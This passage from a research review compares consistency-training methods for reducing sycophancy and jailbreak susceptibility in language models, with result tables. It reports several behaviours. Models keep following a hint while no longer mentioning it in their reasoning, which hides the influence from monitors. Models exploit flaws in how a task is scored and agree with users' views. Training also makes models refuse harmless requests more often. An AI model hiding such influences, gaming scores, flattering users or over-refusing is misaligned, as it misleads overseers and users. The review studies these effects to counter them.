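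BCT lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Gemini and raised it slightly on the other models. ACT lowered it by about 2.5 points on both Gemini and Gemma 2 2B. Training on old responses from a weaker model lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, which is a good reason to use the model's own responses. Irpan and colleagues also trained the models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. BCT was usually more effective than ACT against these, but it also made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

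BCT can have larger side effects in other models. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, found that it lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points. In their alternative, the model under training answers the prompt with the hint, and a frozen copy scores each token of that answer as if the hint were absent. The loss for a token is

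log π(token | prompt with hint) − log π₀(token | clean prompt)

with the preceding tokens of the answer included in both prompts. Averaged over the model's own answers, this is a one-way KL divergence from the distribution with the hint to the original one without it. In three models, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT, and gpt-oss-20b lost no more than about seven points on the general tests. The disadvantage is cost, since the model has to generate new answers throughout training.

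### Four targets on five models

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, add two more targets inside the model. AttCT matches attention weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and MLPCT matches activations in the feed-forward part of each layer. They compared both with BCT and ACT on two Gemma 3 models, two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The averages over the five models are:

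| Training | Excess choice of the hinted answer, held-out set | Excess choice of the hinted answer, MMLU | Agreement with the user's opinions | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 35.0% | 90.3% | 68.2% |
| BCT | 23.6% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 68.0% |
| ACT | 1.1% | 0.4% | 79.7% | 68.1% |
| AttCT | 0.5% | 2.7% | 83.9% | 68.8% |
| MLPCT | 5.9% | 3.5% | 83.8% | 67.9% |

The three methods that act on the model's internals almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer. They did not lower accuracy, so the models had not collapsed to a constant answer. BCT hardly helped, although Irpan and colleagues had found it about as effective as ACT. On Gemma 3 4B, which both groups tested, BCT reduced the excess on the held-out set only from 43.6% to 41.8%.

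The training settings may explain the disagreement. Gautam and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter for a single pass over 4,000 prompts, which may have been too little for BCT. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The weak BCT result therefore doesn't show that matching responses is a poor objective.

None of the methods did well on the opinion test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes this test, in which the user shares their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views, and 50% would indicate no sycophancy. Nearly all of BCT's average improvement came from one model, Gemma 3 27B, whose score fell from 91.7% to 46.2%. The other four models still agreed with the user at least 83% of the time. Learning to disregard a suggested answer seems to transfer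 poorly to cases where the user's description of themselves implies the answer.

Sycophancy rates also depend on how firmly a model holds its answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that counting changed answers doesn't separate this firmness from how far the user's claim moves the model. Answers held by a small margin flip most easily, so training that only made a model more confident would make it look less sycophantic, even if hints still moved its margins as much as before.

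### Hints that the model no longer mentions

BCT trains a model to reproduce a response written without the hint, so it also trains the model not to mention the hint. Imran and colleagues worry that this causes obfuscation, where the hint still influences the answer but the model no longer mentions it. Anyone who reads the model's reasoning to check for undue influence would then find nothing. Rate matching rewards only the choice of option and doesn't constrain the reasoning.

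To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b on prompts that contain an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested both models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, using this kind of hint and five others. They counted how often adding a hint switched the answer to the hinted option, and how often the response mentioned the hint in those cases.

BCT reduced switching more than rate matching did on the kind of hint used in training. On the other kinds, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only rate matching reduced average switching for gpt-oss-20b. BCT also made both models mention the hint much less often. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions on any of the five new kinds of hint, but it did reduce mentions by gpt-oss-20b on the kind used in training.

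The evidence that BCT reduces mentions is good, but the evidence for obfuscation is weaker. Imran and colleagues sampled one answer with the hint and one without, and they acknowledge that some switches are due to chance. The questions were hard, and the models answered at most a quarter of them correctly, so they were often close to guessing. If a model picks the hinted option 20% of the time whether or not the hint is there, it will still switch to that option on 16% of questions (0.8 × 0.2). As training weakens the hint's effect, these chance switches make up a larger share of all switches. A model that ignores the hint has no reason to mention it in such cases, so mentions can fall without any obfuscation.

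Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it sampled about 16,000 responses to them.

### Correct hints and hints in new places

Irpan, Gautam, Imran and their colleagues tested only hints that favour a wrong answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also tested correct hints. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching. For the test, they took questions that the models got wrong without a hint and added one towards either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the drop for correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

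The objectives train the model to ignore every hint, since doing so gives the lowest possible loss. Whether this is a fault depends on how often users are right. About 80% of the hints in this training data were wrong, so ignoring them was sensible. Changing the BCT targets to account for whether the hint was correct mostly weakened the training and did not make the model more selective.

The models also learned to ignore hints mainly in the position used in training, which was always before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. Training with hints in several positions, as Chua and colleagues had done, changed where the protection worked.

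Rate matching seemed to depend less on position, but for Gemma this was partly because the trained model favoured D. It answered D to 54% of the questions without a hint, and a model that favours D will resist most hints towards A, B or C. This is a partial collapse. BCT and ACT have some protection against it because their targets come from the original model, but rate matching measures the clean rate on the model being trained, so a model that always answers D satisfies it perfectly. Imran and colleagues describe an extra reward that would tie the clean rate to its original value, but they did not use it in their experiments.

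### When the clean answer is itself at fault

A model's answer to the clean prompt can be wrong. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, 239 of the 1,213 training hints named the correct answer, but Gemma's clean answer was wrong in 144 of these cases. In those cases, BCT trained the model to reject a correct hint and repeat its own mistake. Training on the majority answer has the same problem when the majority is wrong.

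Africa and Mani tested whether consistency training can also reinforce bad behaviour. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods. The table shows the average change in how often the fault appeared after ACT and BCT, in percentage points:

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broadly harmful behaviour learned from narrow training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
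| Relying on an irrelevant feature of the text | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced the first two faults but increased sycophancy, the fault they were designed to remove. ACT lowered sycophancy in two of 20 runs. BCT lowered it in seven of 20, which is compatible with no consistent effect.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens behaviour that is stable. As evidence, they report that training labels from a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much for the first fault as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than two versions of a prompt.

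They also explain why their result differs from that of Irpan and colleagues, who started with ordinary models whose clean answers were usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the training targets often contained the fault. The researchers had created the fault by training only on examples in which the model confirms a user's answer, and the resulting outputs followed a rigid template of validation and praise. The models may have used this template even when the prompt contained no opinion to agree with, as in a plain request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21.

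A comparison between Llama models supports this explanation. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models, but changed it by an average of only −0.2 points in versions that Meta had already trained as assistants. The risk of higher sycophancy therefore seems greatest when consistency training comes before assistant training.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can make a model consistently unsafe, and they recommend removing clean prompts that already get a bad response. For factual questions, however, this filter needs the correct answers, and anyone who has those could train on them directly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for consistency as a general training goal but would combine it with a loss or reward based on correct answers. They would do this mainly to rule out trivial solutions such as a constant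 answer, but training on correct answers would also counteract any fault in the reference that leads to a wrong answer. They do not test the combination on sycophancy.

Africa and Mani themselves recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before any consistency training, and testing the model for harmful behaviour again afterwards.
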